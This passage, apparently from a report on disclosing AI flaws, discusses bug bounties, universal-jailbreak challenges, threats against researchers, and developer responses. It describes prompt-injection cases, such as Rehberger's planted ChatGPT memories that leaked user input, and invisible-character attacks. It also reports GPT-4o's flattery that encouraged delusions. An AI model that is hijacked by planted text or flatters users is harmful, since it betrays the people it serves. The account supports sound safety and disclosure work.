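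The researcher can reduce the risk by telling the app's maker about the test in advance and asking it to warn the developer. She could also run most of her prompts on the developer's own service and only a few through the app, but that wouldn't give a precise failure rate for the app. To measure that rate precisely, she needs written permission from both companies.

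## Paying for reports

In 2000, rain forest puppy discouraged vendors from paying finders because others might mistake the payment for extortion. A bug bounty is a company's promise to pay outsiders for valid reports within a stated scope. It avoids most of the risk of looking like extortion because the company makes the offer before anyone has found anything. Piao and colleagues found that 40% of the AI vendors they studied ran a bounty, and another 16% accepted reports under a written policy but didn't pay for them.

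### How a bounty works

Suppose a researcher finds that a web page can make Google's Gemini app delete events from a user's calendar. She first checks the scope of Google's AI bounty, the list of products and flaws the company will pay for. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the bounty covers attacks that change a victim's account or data, so her finding should qualify. She then has to supply proof, usually steps that Google's staff can repeat. Anthropic's security bounty has a similar rule and pays nothing for a report that isn't detailed enough to reproduce.

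Google's reviewers next judge severity, which depends on what an attacker could do and to which product. A report of this kind of attack earns up to $20,000 for a top-tier product such as Gemini and up to $15,000 for a middle-tier product. With bonuses, the top reward is $30,000 (Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*).

Two more rules can cost the researcher her payment. Under the duplicate rule, a company pays only the first person to report a flaw. Under the confidentiality rule, she must keep the flaw private until the company fixes it or agrees to publication.

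### What companies get for their money

Netscape, which made an early web browser, pioneered bug bounties in 1995, according to *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021). HackerOne began hosting other organizations' programs in 2013, and in 2016 the Pentagon offered hackers money to break into its systems.

Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner examined three years of bounties for Google's Chrome and Mozilla's Firefox browsers in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (2013).

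| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $580,000 | $570,000 |
| Bounties paid | 501 | 190 |
| Average cost per bounty | $1,160 | $3,000 |
| Share of patched flaws found through the bounty | 28% | 24% |

Each program cost about $190,000 a year. A company might spend roughly that on one or two full-time security researchers, who would be unlikely to find a quarter of a browser's flaws. SecurityWeek reported the study's estimate that bounties were between two and hundreds of times as cost-effective as hiring experts. Sridhar and Ng (2021) also found bounties cost-effective in a large set of HackerOne data, though Ng worked for HackerOne.

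Bounties are cheap partly because the company pays for the flaws researchers find but not for the search. Most people who earned a reward from either browser program earned only one, and few could have made a living from the rewards. The totals also leave out the cost of the staff who read the reports, which has since grown.

Bounties work best with many participants. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programs on HackerOne. A program with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many flaws found. Recruiting more people might not have the same effect, since large products attract more researchers and may also have more flaws. But each researcher found only a limited number of flaws in any one program, which suggests that a company needs people with different skills more than extra hours from the same few experts.

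The number of valid reports per week also fell after a program's launch, roughly in proportion to t^−0.4, where t is the number of weeks since launch. After a year, a typical program was getting about a fifth as many per week as in its first week. Rewards rose for later finds, but not enough to make up for the difficulty of finding them, so researchers moved to newer programs.

Higher rewards can bring some researchers back. In July 2024 Google raised its top reward for flaws in its most important services from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, found that Google received 6 such flaws in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the 6 months after it. Experienced researchers had shifted toward these flaws, and a small group of very productive newcomers had joined. Overall, doubling the average reward was associated with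 only about 20% more flaws. Most of the study team worked for Google. The company also launched a separate bounty for its cloud products during the same period, which may explain some of the increase. Still, the results suggest that high rewards are effective for finding severe flaws but do little to increase the total number found.

### Why behavioral flaws are hard to price

A bounty works only if the company can check the claim with little effort, someone is responsible for the product, the flaw can be fixed, and the payment rises with the harm. The calendar attack meets all four conditions, but behavioral flaws often fail to meet at least one.

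Of the problems with paying for reports, checking them costs the most. Suppose an ordinary security report takes an hour to check, staff time costs $100 an hour, and one report in ten is valid. The company spends $1,000 on checking for each valid report. Now suppose a researcher reports that a chatbot encourages delusions in 0.2% of relevant conversations, and confirming this takes about 1,500 tests. If a person needs a minute to judge each reply, checking takes 25 hours and costs $2,500. If one such report in ten is valid, the company spends $25,000 for each valid report, before any reward. An AI model could judge the replies much more cheaply, but someone would have to check its judgments.

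When a developer runs its own chatbot, it is usually clear who should pay for a report. But when a company builds a tutoring app on another company's model, each could reasonably say that the other should pay.

The duplicate rule is harder to apply when a problem has no fix. Once Google's engineers repair the calendar attack, a later report of a similar attack is probably a new finding. A tendency to flatter users may remain for years, so the company must either pay for it repeatedly or reject everyone after the first reporter. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded problems the company already knew about. That rule could exclude almost every report about model behavior, since every developer knows that its models sometimes flatter, invent facts and give bad advice. A better rule would pay for information the developer didn't have, such as evidence that the flattery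 gets much worse when a user mentions an illness.

The last difficulty is deciding how much to pay for a report. The harm from a behavioral flaw depends on how bad the result is, how often it happens and how many people it reaches, and an outsider rarely knows the last of these. Paying for the most shocking transcript would reward the wrong reports. A horrifying reply that occurs once in a million conversations would win most contests, but it may matter less than a reply that mildly encourages a delusion and occurs 2,000 times in a million.

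Piao and colleagues found that 20 of the 33 bounty programs with public prices for AI flaws used the same prices as for other flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the worst ordinary flaw. These programs mostly dealt with flaws that resemble security holes, so their prices are a poor guide to what a company would pay for evidence of manipulation.

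### The main AI bounties

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, is the broadest standing offer from a large developer. It pays for reports of agents that are hijacked, that perform a forbidden action on OpenAI's own website at scale, or that do something else that could plausibly cause material harm. OpenAI's safety and security teams sort the reports together and can move a report between the safety and security bounties, so a researcher who chooses the wrong form shouldn't lose her reward.

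OpenAI's requirement that a hijacking work at least half the time makes reports easy to check, but it is a poor measure of harm. If a hidden instruction works on an agent only 10% of the time, an attacker who gets 1,000 agents to read it will hijack about 100 of them. Short tests are also unreliable near that threshold. An attack with a true success rate of 50% has about a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than five times in ten attempts. OpenAI could avoid both problems by paying less for attacks that work less often, instead of paying nothing below 50%.

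The excluded jailbreaks include those that only return information easily found with a search engine. OpenAI's case-by-case exception for harmful flaws with a specific fix might cover a chatbot that reveals how to hide an eating disorder when a teenager uses a certain phrasing. The exception probably wouldn't cover a general tendency to encourage delusions.

Google announced its current AI bounty in October 2025, after paying more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products under earlier rules. The bounty covers attacks on accounts, theft of private data or model parameters, and attacks that persistently manipulate a victim's AI system. Jailbreaks, prompt injections and "alignment issues" don't qualify on their own. Google said a bounty is meant to get security and abuse problems reported directly and rewarded promptly, and is the wrong format for problems with content. It asks people to report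 content problems through the product, with details of the model and the conversation.

Google's reason is good for a single offensive reply, which a user can report with one click and no expert needs to assess. It is weaker for a researcher with 1,500 logged tests, because a feedback button is designed for one conversation at a time. She needs somewhere to send her study, even if Google doesn't pay for it.

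### Rewards for universal jailbreaks

Developers pay for universal jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The developer can write a fixed list of dangerous questions in advance, and a jailbreak succeeds if it gets detailed answers to all of them. A reported jailbreak is therefore far easier to check than most claims about model behavior. The developer also owns the safeguards and can change its filters in response.

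Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two such tests of the company's filters. In the first, Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype, meaning a single jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. Nobody succeeded, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

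Anthropic then opened an improved version to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Two days in, it offered $10,000 to the first person to get through all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Anthropic paid the two advertised prizes and added $25,000 for the other two successful participants, bringing the total to $55,000.

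That is about $15 per hour of testing, and nearly everyone worked for nothing, so Anthropic got a high return on its money. In HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, Salia Asanova, one of the winners, praised the "high return on investment".

The two tests also show why an unclaimed reward is weak evidence that a model is safe. The public test involved only a few hundred more hours of effort but produced four successes, although the filters and questions had changed, so the results aren't directly comparable. The public test was also easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants had an automatic grader that told them whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions. Anthropic also left its filters unchanged during the week, while in normal use it could have blocked a method after noticing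 it.

Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic's earlier test rewarded only a universal jailbreak, since a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would also have revealed a concerning gap. A tester who gets answers to seven of ten questions has found something useful, but an all-or-nothing rule gives her little reason to report it and some reason to keep it for another contest.

Rewards for universal jailbreaks have risen since then. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for verified universal jailbreaks of an unreleased system. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into a continuing private program and raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000. It may also give smaller awards for partial success. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a nondisclosure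 agreement.

The reward is still less than a third of OpenAI's new maximum for the worst ordinary security flaws, which *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reported as nearly $172,000. A jailbreak that gave real help with a biological weapon could do far more harm than most security flaws. But the price also has to reflect how hard the flaw is to find, and a jailbreak of a hosted model loses much of its value once the developer blocks it. Google's experience suggests that OpenAI could attract more skilled testers by paying more.

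Selecting participants also reduces the variety of people looking for problems. Maillart and colleagues warned that private programs shrink the pool of researchers in this way. OpenAI has a good reason to vet people who will try to extract weapons information, but affiliation is a poor guide to who is good at finding jailbreaks.

### Do bounties buy silence?

A bounty gives a company influence over publication. A researcher who wants to be paid may have to accept the company's secrecy terms, and if those terms have no end date, she can no longer threaten to publish, which might have made the company act. Anthropic's security bounty has such terms. OpenAI's announcement of its biology bounty doesn't state what the nondisclosure agreement covers or when it ends. Bounty programs outside AI had already drawn similar criticism. Wang and colleagues cite work by Telang and Hydari that criticized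 some programs for a lack of transparency and recommended disclosure standards to prevent delays in patching.

Developers have a strong reason to keep jailbreaks that elicit weapons information secret. A program that paid people $50,000 to find working methods and then let them publish immediately could make everyone less safe.

This justifies keeping the method secret, but not the result. Three days after its public challenge ended, Anthropic published the results, including how many people had succeeded and the general kinds of technique they had used. It named the winners soon afterward. This showed readers that determined people could get past the filters, but not how to do it. OpenAI could let its participants state which model they tested, how long they spent and whether they succeeded. If the agreement forbids even that, the public depends on OpenAI to announce its own failures.

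Bounties currently keep fewer findings secret than critics might fear, because they seldom cover the flaws that users most need to hear about. The self-harm researcher is free to publish partly because nobody has offered her a reward. If developers start paying for reports of behavioral flaws, they should not copy the secrecy terms from their security programs. If a company paid $10,000 for a study showing that its chatbot harmed teenagers and then kept the study private for a year, that would be close to a cover-up.

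Before accepting a bounty's terms, a researcher should find out whether they cover work she has already done, whether they still apply if the company rejects her report, and when they end. The second question is especially important for behavioral flaws, because a company could decide that her finding isn't a flaw and still forbid her to discuss it.

### Bounties for bias and bad documentation

Twitter tried a broader kind of bounty in 2021. It published the code of an algorithm that chose which part of a photo to show in a preview and offered prizes of $500 to $3,500 for evidence that it caused harm. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, altered computer-generated faces and showed that the algorithm tended to favor faces that were younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Entries didn't have to involve an attack, and the judges considered how many people a harm could affect. The contest was fairly easy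 to judge because the algorithm did one narrow job and anyone could run the code. Twitter had already cut back its use of automatic cropping, so reports of harm posed little risk to the company.

The 2024 DEF CON exercise applied the idea to OLMo, a general-purpose language model. Participants earned money by showing that its model card needed correcting. Paying for corrections to a model card solves several of the problems with pricing behavior. Judges can compare the evidence with a written claim, the card's publisher is clearly responsible for that claim, and the publisher can correct a false statement in minutes even when nobody knows how to correct the model. Even if few users read the card, the correction is a definite result that a company can pay for.

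McGregor and colleagues reported that the organizers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund, an average of $37 for each of the 200 reports. The organizers first asked for evidence of systematic failure. When participants kept submitting single prompts, the judges introduced a $50 reward for interesting examples and kept $500 for systematic flaws. The small reward kept people interested but also encouraged them to mass-produce jailbreaks. By the end of the first day, the judges had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks and required participants to show a more general failure.

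The security engineer who had been frustrated by the judges' demands later earned $2,350, including two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus. The remaining $350 amounts to seven $50 rewards. McGregor and colleagues thought he wouldn't have persisted without the small payments, and wouldn't have produced his best work if the judges had kept paying for single jailbreaks. His experience supports paying a little for early findings and limiting how many of these payments each person can collect, though one person's experience can't establish the right prices.

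If each report took an average of one hour to judge at $100 an hour, judging would have cost $20,000, almost three times as much as the rewards. McGregor and colleagues compared each report to a small scientific paper that needed peer review. The judges did quick checks before detailed ones and sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the flaw was insignificant. They also explained to participants in person what evidence was missing.

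The judges also needed varied expertise, because they had to decide whether a chemical formula was dangerous and whether legal advice was wrong. They were lucky to have a lawyer's knowledge available. Most participants were hackers who concentrated on getting past the filter, so the reports were more alike than a public program's would be. McGregor and colleagues suggested that a developer that can't judge reports about some use of its model should consider ruling out that use and training the model to refuse it. That is reasonable for a specialized product, but it could mean that a general chatbot refuses medical questions because its developer has no doctor to judge the reports.

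### Floods of AI-written reports

A bounty also gives people a reason to submit guesses, and with AI, guessing takes almost no effort. A model can write a convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist, which someone then has to investigate. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program used in a huge number of products, ended their bounty because of such reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, hoped that ending the payments would remove the incentive to send them.

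Much larger organizations have had the same problem. The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for reports of flaws in widely used free software, paused submissions, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). Keverenge (2026) recalled in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that Google had warned in March about a surge of AI-generated reports, some of them describing imaginary bugs. On October 1, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bounty, which had paid between $100 and $31,337. It said that automated submissions were increasing and that the "vast majority" of them were invalid. Google expects to give an update in early 2027, and its AI bounty is a separate program, according to Poireault's *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*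 (2026).

A flood of reports can severely hurt honest researchers. Suppose a team can read 200 reports a week and receives 100, 20 of them genuine. It reads them all. If the total rises to 1,000, with 25 genuine, and the team reads 200 at random, it will reach only about 5 of the genuine ones. The rest join a queue that grows by 800 reports a week. In October, TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026) observed that capable bug hunters were losing rewards because Google's staff couldn't keep up.

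AI models also find thousands of real flaws, so a company that rejected every report written with AI would lose good ones. Some vendors instead ask researchers to disclose when they have used AI, which is sensible but relies on the honesty of people who may be sending fabricated bugs.

Martin (2026) argued in *Google stopped paying for tails* that reports have become a commodity and that the valuable work is now validating and fixing flaws. Martin's company sells security tools, so the argument suits its business, but Google seems to be moving in a similar direction. It encouraged researchers affected by the pause to try its other bounties or a program that rewards patches. In May it raised its top Android reward to $1.5 million to attract people to complex flaws that AI is less likely to find.

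These remedies would work less well for behavioral flaws. An outsider can't write a patch for a model she can't retrain. Unlike reports of imaginary bugs, reports that a chatbot once gave a terrible answer are usually true. Anyone with a script can collect thousands of such answers, nearly all useless to the developer, and an automatic check that the answers occurred would accept them all. The OLMo judges had this problem even though the hackers typed their prompts by hand.

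McGregor and colleagues recommended filtering submissions by each person's record, as bounty platforms do for their commercial clients. This would save time, but it favors people who have already found security flaws. The researcher who noticed the legal advice problem had a background in policy and in testing neural networks, and such a filter might have excluded her. A nurse who notices that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about insulin will have no record.

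A small refundable deposit might be fairer. Suppose a researcher deposits $20 with each report, the company returns it unless the report is invalid, and a valid report earns $500. Someone whose guesses are right 1% of the time would lose about $15 per report on average, while someone who is right half the time would gain $240. The company shouldn't keep the lost deposits, since it would then profit from rejecting reports, and it would need to waive deposits for people who can't pay. For behavioral flaws, it could also require a minimum number of logged tests and require related prompts to be submitted as one report. That would help a careful newcomer more than a rule based on reputation would.

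### Motives other than money

Few people search for flaws only for the money. Some programs on HackerOne pay nothing and still receive reports. Maillart and colleagues noted that a rare or critical find can make a researcher's career, and that Uber used its 2016 bounty partly to find people to hire. They warned that recruiting this way might drive away researchers who didn't expect a job. Participants' results at DEF CON counted toward their record on Bugcrowd, which gives people with good records access to more programs.

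Academics are rewarded mainly for publishing, so a bounty that requires indefinite secrecy may leave them worse off. A doctoral student, for example, could accept $5,000 and then be unable to publish a year's work. Other people test a chatbot because it harmed someone they know, and they mostly want the company to change it and warn other users.

The self-harm researcher belongs partly to both groups. She might welcome payment for her 5,000 prompts, but a large prize wouldn't make up for a ban on publishing. A developer could offer her public credit, free use of the model and a written reply explaining what it had changed. These might cost less than a medium-sized security bounty and would suit her better.

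## How developer hostility and openness change reporting

The self-harm researcher can get a written reply only if she sends the chatbot company a report, and she may be afraid to. She has to guess what the company will do with the report, mostly from how it has treated other people.

A hostile company may retaliate against a tester for testing its product or publishing what she found. It may sue her, threaten to sue, or cut off her access, for example by banning her account. It may also ignore her report, or play it down by calling a dangerous answer expected behavior. An open company has a reporting channel that outsiders can find. It replies, fixes what it can, credits the tester and leaves her free to publish.

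Most companies mix openness and hostility. Anthropic, for example, promises to acknowledge security reports quickly but decides when the researcher may publish. Silence is also hard to interpret, because the team may be either overworked or contemptuous.

The company's behavior affects which of four things happens to a flaw:

- Nobody does the research that would find it.
- Someone finds it but tells nobody.
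- The finder reports it privately.
- The finder publishes it without notice.

Whether a private report is better than publication depends on the flaw. The first two outcomes are bad for any flaw, because nobody fixes it and nobody gets a warning.

### The finder's choice in numbers

Suppose a fix is worth 10 to a finder, and reporting costs her 1 in time and trouble. An open developer has a 60% chance of fixing the flaw, so a private report is worth

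0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5

A hostile developer has a 10% chance of fixing it, and there is a 2% risk that it does something that costs her 200, such as suing her. A private report is then worth

0.1 × 10 − 0.02 × 200 − 1 = −4

She could instead publish under a pseudonym. If this has a 30% chance of embarrassing the developer into a fix, it is worth

0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2

Silence is worth 0, so she reports privately to the open developer and publishes the flaw in the hostile developer's model. But a pseudonym may not protect her, because the developer of a hosted model can search its logs for the prompts she published and find her account. If publishing carries the same 2% risk, it is worth −2, and she stays silent.

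The hostile developer in this example both ignores reports and retaliates. Either habit would be enough to lose her private report, assuming that safe pseudonymous publication is always worth 2:

| Developer | Chance of a fix | Risk of losing 200 | Value of a private report | Her best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes flaws, never retaliates | 60% | 0% | 5 | Report privately |
| Fixes flaws, sometimes retaliates | 60% | 2% | 1 | Publish under a pseudonym |
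| Ignores reports, never retaliates | 10% | 0% | 0 | Publish under a pseudonym |
| Ignores reports, sometimes retaliates | 10% | 2% | −4 | Publish under a pseudonym |

Once the risk of retaliation passes 1.5%, the finder stops reporting privately, even to a developer that fixes most flaws. She might do as well to go through a coordinator that accepts anonymous reports, such as CERT/CC, as to publish. If the coordinator's deadline also gave a 30% chance of a fix, her payoff would be the same 2, and attackers wouldn't learn the method in the meantime.

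The researcher must first decide whether to test the model at all. Suppose the effort of testing lowers her payoff by 2, and she has a 50% chance of finding a flaw. Testing the open developer's model is worth 0.5 × 5 − 2 = 0.5, and testing the hostile developer's model is worth 0.5 × 2 − 2 = −1. She therefore doesn't test the hostile developer's model, even though she could have published safely.

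*Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) presents a thought experiment in which the company's response is certain. If the researchers tell the company first, it will start a legal battle that stops them from publishing for at least three years, and it won't start on a patch. If they publish first, they face no legal action. Private notice usually protects users, but here it would leave them exposed and uninformed during the legal battle.

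### What security researchers say about silence and threats

In 2016 a working group convened by the NTIA published *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, a survey of 414 security researchers from 51 countries. Three in five said the threat of legal action might keep them from working with a vendor. Yet 92% normally used some form of coordinated disclosure, which means many of those who feared legal trouble still reported flaws.

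The vendors' silence seems to have changed more decisions. More than a quarter of the researchers had published a flaw because a vendor missed a deadline for responding, and another 20% had considered it. Although 95% expected the vendor to tell them when it had fixed the problem, only 58% were told. In return for a report, 70% expected regular communication and 15% expected money. The organizers recruited through press coverage, social media and personal networks, and warned that the sample probably favored people already interested in disclosure. People who had given up reporting years earlier would have been less likely to answer.

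Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, asked 159 people who hunt for bug bounties to rate the problems they faced. They converted the ratings into scores that predict which of two problems a hunter will rate as worse. Poor responsiveness scored highest, at 0.130, and legal threats scored 0.028, second from the bottom. The chance that a hunter considers poor responsiveness the bigger problem is therefore

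0.130 / (0.130 + 0.028) ≈ 82%

Hunters still worry about lawsuits. In interviews, 16 of 24 said that a bounty without a legal safe harbor was risky, and six wouldn't consider one. When hunters rated what they look for in a program, safe harbor scored 0.098, not far below the reward at 0.120. They probably face few legal threats because they choose companies that have promised not to sue. The low score for legal threats is therefore a poor guide for uninvited researchers, such as the self-harm researcher.

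Frustrating replies can also discourage researchers from reporting bugs or tempt them to exploit the bugs instead. In interviews, two bug hunters told Akgul and colleagues that they might not report a bug if they expected an argument about whether it was in scope. Another said that exploiting bugs becomes more attractive when a program is frustrating to deal with.

The best evidence on uninvited testers comes from *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017), in which Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues had four researchers ask 75 companies for permission to test a consumer product. The study left out 22 companies, either because the request may never have arrived or because the exchange broke down over things like phone calls. Of the remaining 53, academics got permission from 13 of the 33 they approached, and independent researchers from 2 of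 20. Most of the other 18 companies approached by independents never replied. Four of the 15 companies that agreed wanted editorial control over the published report.

The study had trouble recruiting researchers to make the requests. Three people agreed and then withdrew, two of them because they feared retribution from companies they dealt with regularly.

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues also surveyed 110 vulnerability researchers found through public mailing lists. Of the respondents, 49% had feared legal action over their work, and 53% of those (about a quarter of the whole sample) had changed or dropped a project as a result. Companies had threatened 22% with legal action, and two people had been defendants in court.

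To avoid leading respondents, the survey listed legal concerns alongside four other possible reasons for not studying a product, such as a lack of computing equipment. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly with the legal reason as with the others. In written comments, they described most of the outcomes listed above. Some avoided companies known to threaten researchers, one "sat on a vuln for a decade", and others published anonymously or gave their findings to a journalist. Only about 8% of the people invited completed the survey, and those with experiences to report may have been more willing to respond.

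These figures give a rough check on the 2% risk in the example. If each researcher had reported 20 flaws in a career, a 22% chance of ever receiving a threat would mean about a 1.2% risk per report. But few of the threats led to court, so with an ordinary company a loss of 200 would be much rarer than that. The example is realistic only for a developer known to be unusually aggressive.

The newer *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 journalists in December 2025 and January 2026, and 52% of the researchers had received a legal threat. This higher figure isn't evidence that threats have increased since 2017, because it was presented as a survey about threats, which would attract people who had received them.

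Of the survey respondents who had received a threat, 63% didn't retract or change their work. But 44% of all respondents said that fear of threats had affected what they did, including some who had never received one. A threat may therefore discourage people who hear about it even if it doesn't stop the person who receives it. A company's lawyers would see only how the recipient responds, and might conclude that their letters do no harm.

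A company that frightens a researcher into silence can't assume that the flaw will stay secret. For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and Britain about 130 projects and incidents involving legal risk. They also interviewed eight professionals who help researchers in legal trouble. Because they chose people with such experience, the study can't show how common legal risk is. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), a summary of the study, describes people who stockpiled unreported vulnerabilities because they feared the consequences of disclosing them. According to Disclose.io's account, *Above the Parapets*, strangers had offered three of them "life-changing money" for their stockpiles and their silence. One researcher who described such an offer turned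 it down but admitted to thinking about it.

The interviewees mentioned contracts more often than any other source of legal risk, ahead of the CFAA. This matters for chatbots because everyone who tests a hosted model has accepted its terms of service. Pisaniello and colleagues quoted a lawyer who had often seen companies withdraw threats once the researcher had a lawyer. If many threats are bluffs, free legal advice could keep many findings from being suppressed.

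### People who test AI models

Nobody appears to have asked a large sample of AI testers how often developers threaten, ban or ignore them. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts in 2025, but mostly for help designing a reporting form, and many of the experts worked for organizations that receive reports. The AI researchers among them said existing systems left them unsure whether they could stay anonymous or publish.

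The closest thing to testimony comes from 2024, when Longpre and colleagues summarized informal discussions with others who test AI models. An account ban disrupted more than the project that had triggered it, because researchers needed the same access for their other work. Many waited to see what happened to the first people who tried a kind of test, then copied those who had not been penalized. Some shared sensitive findings only with close contacts.

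Some also chose milder subjects, for example testing text when images would have been more revealing. A count of published papers would suggest healthy activity, though the most dangerous behavior would go untested. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) adds that some AI researchers have been told to redact parts of their findings. The people in the 2024 discussions were campaigning for a safe harbor, so they probably heard more bad stories than good ones.

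A better comparison is a pair of flaws that Nicholas Boucher, Ross Anderson and their colleagues reported at about the same time. Both used invisible or misleading characters. Trojan Source made program code look harmless to a human reviewer while the computer read it differently. Bad Characters made language-processing systems misread text that looked normal to a person. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Talking Trojan* described them as breaking almost all computer languages and almost all large language-processing tools.

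The team gave 19 suppliers 99 days' notice of Trojan Source. All 19 acknowledged the report, and nine committed to a patch. Piao and colleagues report that the second flaw, which affected commercial AI systems, got little response and that most of the providers did not fix it at the time. The finders were equally well known and careful in both cases, so the recipients or the flaws probably explain the difference.

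Boucher and Anderson's *Talking Trojan* (2022) used the software disclosure to compare companies with nonprofits, and companies that handled reports themselves with those that outsourced them. This was a natural experiment because every recipient was told of the same flaw, but it can't fully separate recipients' attitudes from the difficulty of fixing the flaw. A supplier can make a code editor display hidden characters, but an AI provider may not have known how to make a model ignore them without harming its handling of languages that need them. AI companies then also had less practice at receiving reports than today's developers do.

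### Threats that became public

In 2000 a music industry group offered a prize to anyone who could defeat its new copy protection. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, and several colleagues succeeded and gave up the prize so they could publish. In April 2001 the industry warned them that publishing could violate the DMCA, and they withdrew their paper from a conference. They went to court for the right to publish. The industry said it had no plans to sue, and they presented the paper in August.

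In 2005, Michael Lynn planned to show the Black Hat security conference how an attacker could take control of Cisco's routers through a flaw Cisco had already patched. Cisco and Lynn's employer tried to stop him, and workers tore his slides out of the printed conference books. Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway. The two companies sued him the same day, and he settled by agreeing not to discuss the material again.

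In 2008 three MIT students were due to explain at DEF CON how to forge value on Boston's transit cards. The transit authority sued, and a judge blocked the talk for ten days, but the organizers had already handed out the slides. The authority also attached the students' confidential report to its public court filing, which revealed details the students had meant to keep private.

In each of these cases the threat brought the finding more attention. But a threat that works leaves no talk and no news story, so a researcher who "just bowed and pulled the talk", as one of Park and Thomas's interviewees put it, is harder to find than Lynn. These cases therefore don't show that threats usually backfire.

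X Corp.'s suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate is closer to the self-harm researcher's position because it concerned harmful content rather than a security hole. The center, a nonprofit, had reported that the social network X left hateful posts online. X sued in July 2023, claiming that the center had broken X's terms of service by collecting posts and had cost the company millions of dollars in advertising. In March 2024 a federal judge dismissed the case and found that X was trying to punish the center for criticizing it. Few independent testers could afford the eight months of legal work it took to win the dismissal.

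AI developers can act against researchers without going to court by closing their accounts. In late 2023 Reid Southen, a film concept artist, showed that Midjourney would produce near copies of frames from well-known films, sometimes from short prompts that didn't ask for them. Midjourney banned him, then banned the new accounts he opened to continue. Longpre and colleagues cited the case as an example of suspension without warning or justification. Southen and the psychologist Gary Marcus still published the finding in January 2024. Southen then helped propose the safe harbor for AI research.

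X's terms of service have since become more explicit. PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, reported that from January 15, 2026, they would forbid jailbreaking, prompt injection and "prompt engineering" meant to override safety controls, and that users who broke the rule could lose their accounts. Other developers already had rules against getting around safeguards. A tester who has read X's clause can't claim she didn't know the rule, and as PiunikaWeb describes it, the clause has no exception for research.

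When the new terms became known, Reddit closed a forum where more than 229,000 members discussed jailbreaks. PiunikaWeb wrote that this looked like a coordinated effort by large platforms, but offered little evidence beyond the timing. Members moved to Discord servers and decentralized services. Many of them wanted to misuse the models, so Reddit had a case for closing the forum. But developers could easily read the public forum, and they will find it harder to learn about jailbreaks shared in private groups.

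### Developers that fixed the problem

In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that a malicious document could plant false memories in ChatGPT, which would then use them in later conversations. OpenAI closed the report, calling it a safety issue rather than a security issue. Rehberger then showed OpenAI that a planted memory could make ChatGPT's Mac app send him everything the user typed. OpenAI fixed the leak in September, although documents could still plant memories.

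OpenAI deserves only partial credit for this. It belittled the first report because of its category, and Rehberger persisted when many people would have given up or published. But OpenAI didn't retaliate, it changed the product, and Rehberger was free to describe the whole exchange afterward. As he showed, a finder can answer a dismissal by demonstrating harm to someone else, but people who report behavioral flaws often can't do that until a user gets hurt.

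OpenAI responded faster to a behavioral flaw in April 2025, after it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted conversations in which the model praised terrible ideas and encouraged people's delusions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. The company later explained how its training had caused the flattery and admitted that some of its testers had felt something was wrong before the release.

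Nobody gave OpenAI private notice, and notice would probably have added little. OpenAI could act quickly because it still had the previous version of the model. If a flaw appears in every version, an equally cooperative developer has no unaffected version to restore and might take months to fix it.

The 2024 attack that recovered part of a model's parameters is a better example of private reporting, but that flaw had a specific fix, which makes it much easier for a developer to be open.

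### Why developers are cautious

Companies have better reasons for caution than the famous lawsuits suggest. Many companies that gave permission in the 2017 study worried about their customers and asked testers to attack only accounts that belonged to the testers. One lawyer wouldn't advise a client to agree until the researchers explained what they meant by a promise to "coordinate" publication, which is a fair question to ask before giving up a right to sue. Another company cited restrictions in its contracts.

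Fixing a problem can also be harder than it looks from outside. *Security Research Threats*, Disclose.io's site about legal threats to researchers, warns that a vendor may have to maintain many versions of its code across hundreds of platforms. AI developers also have trouble telling testers from attackers, and the staff who should answer a careful report may be busy with worthless ones.

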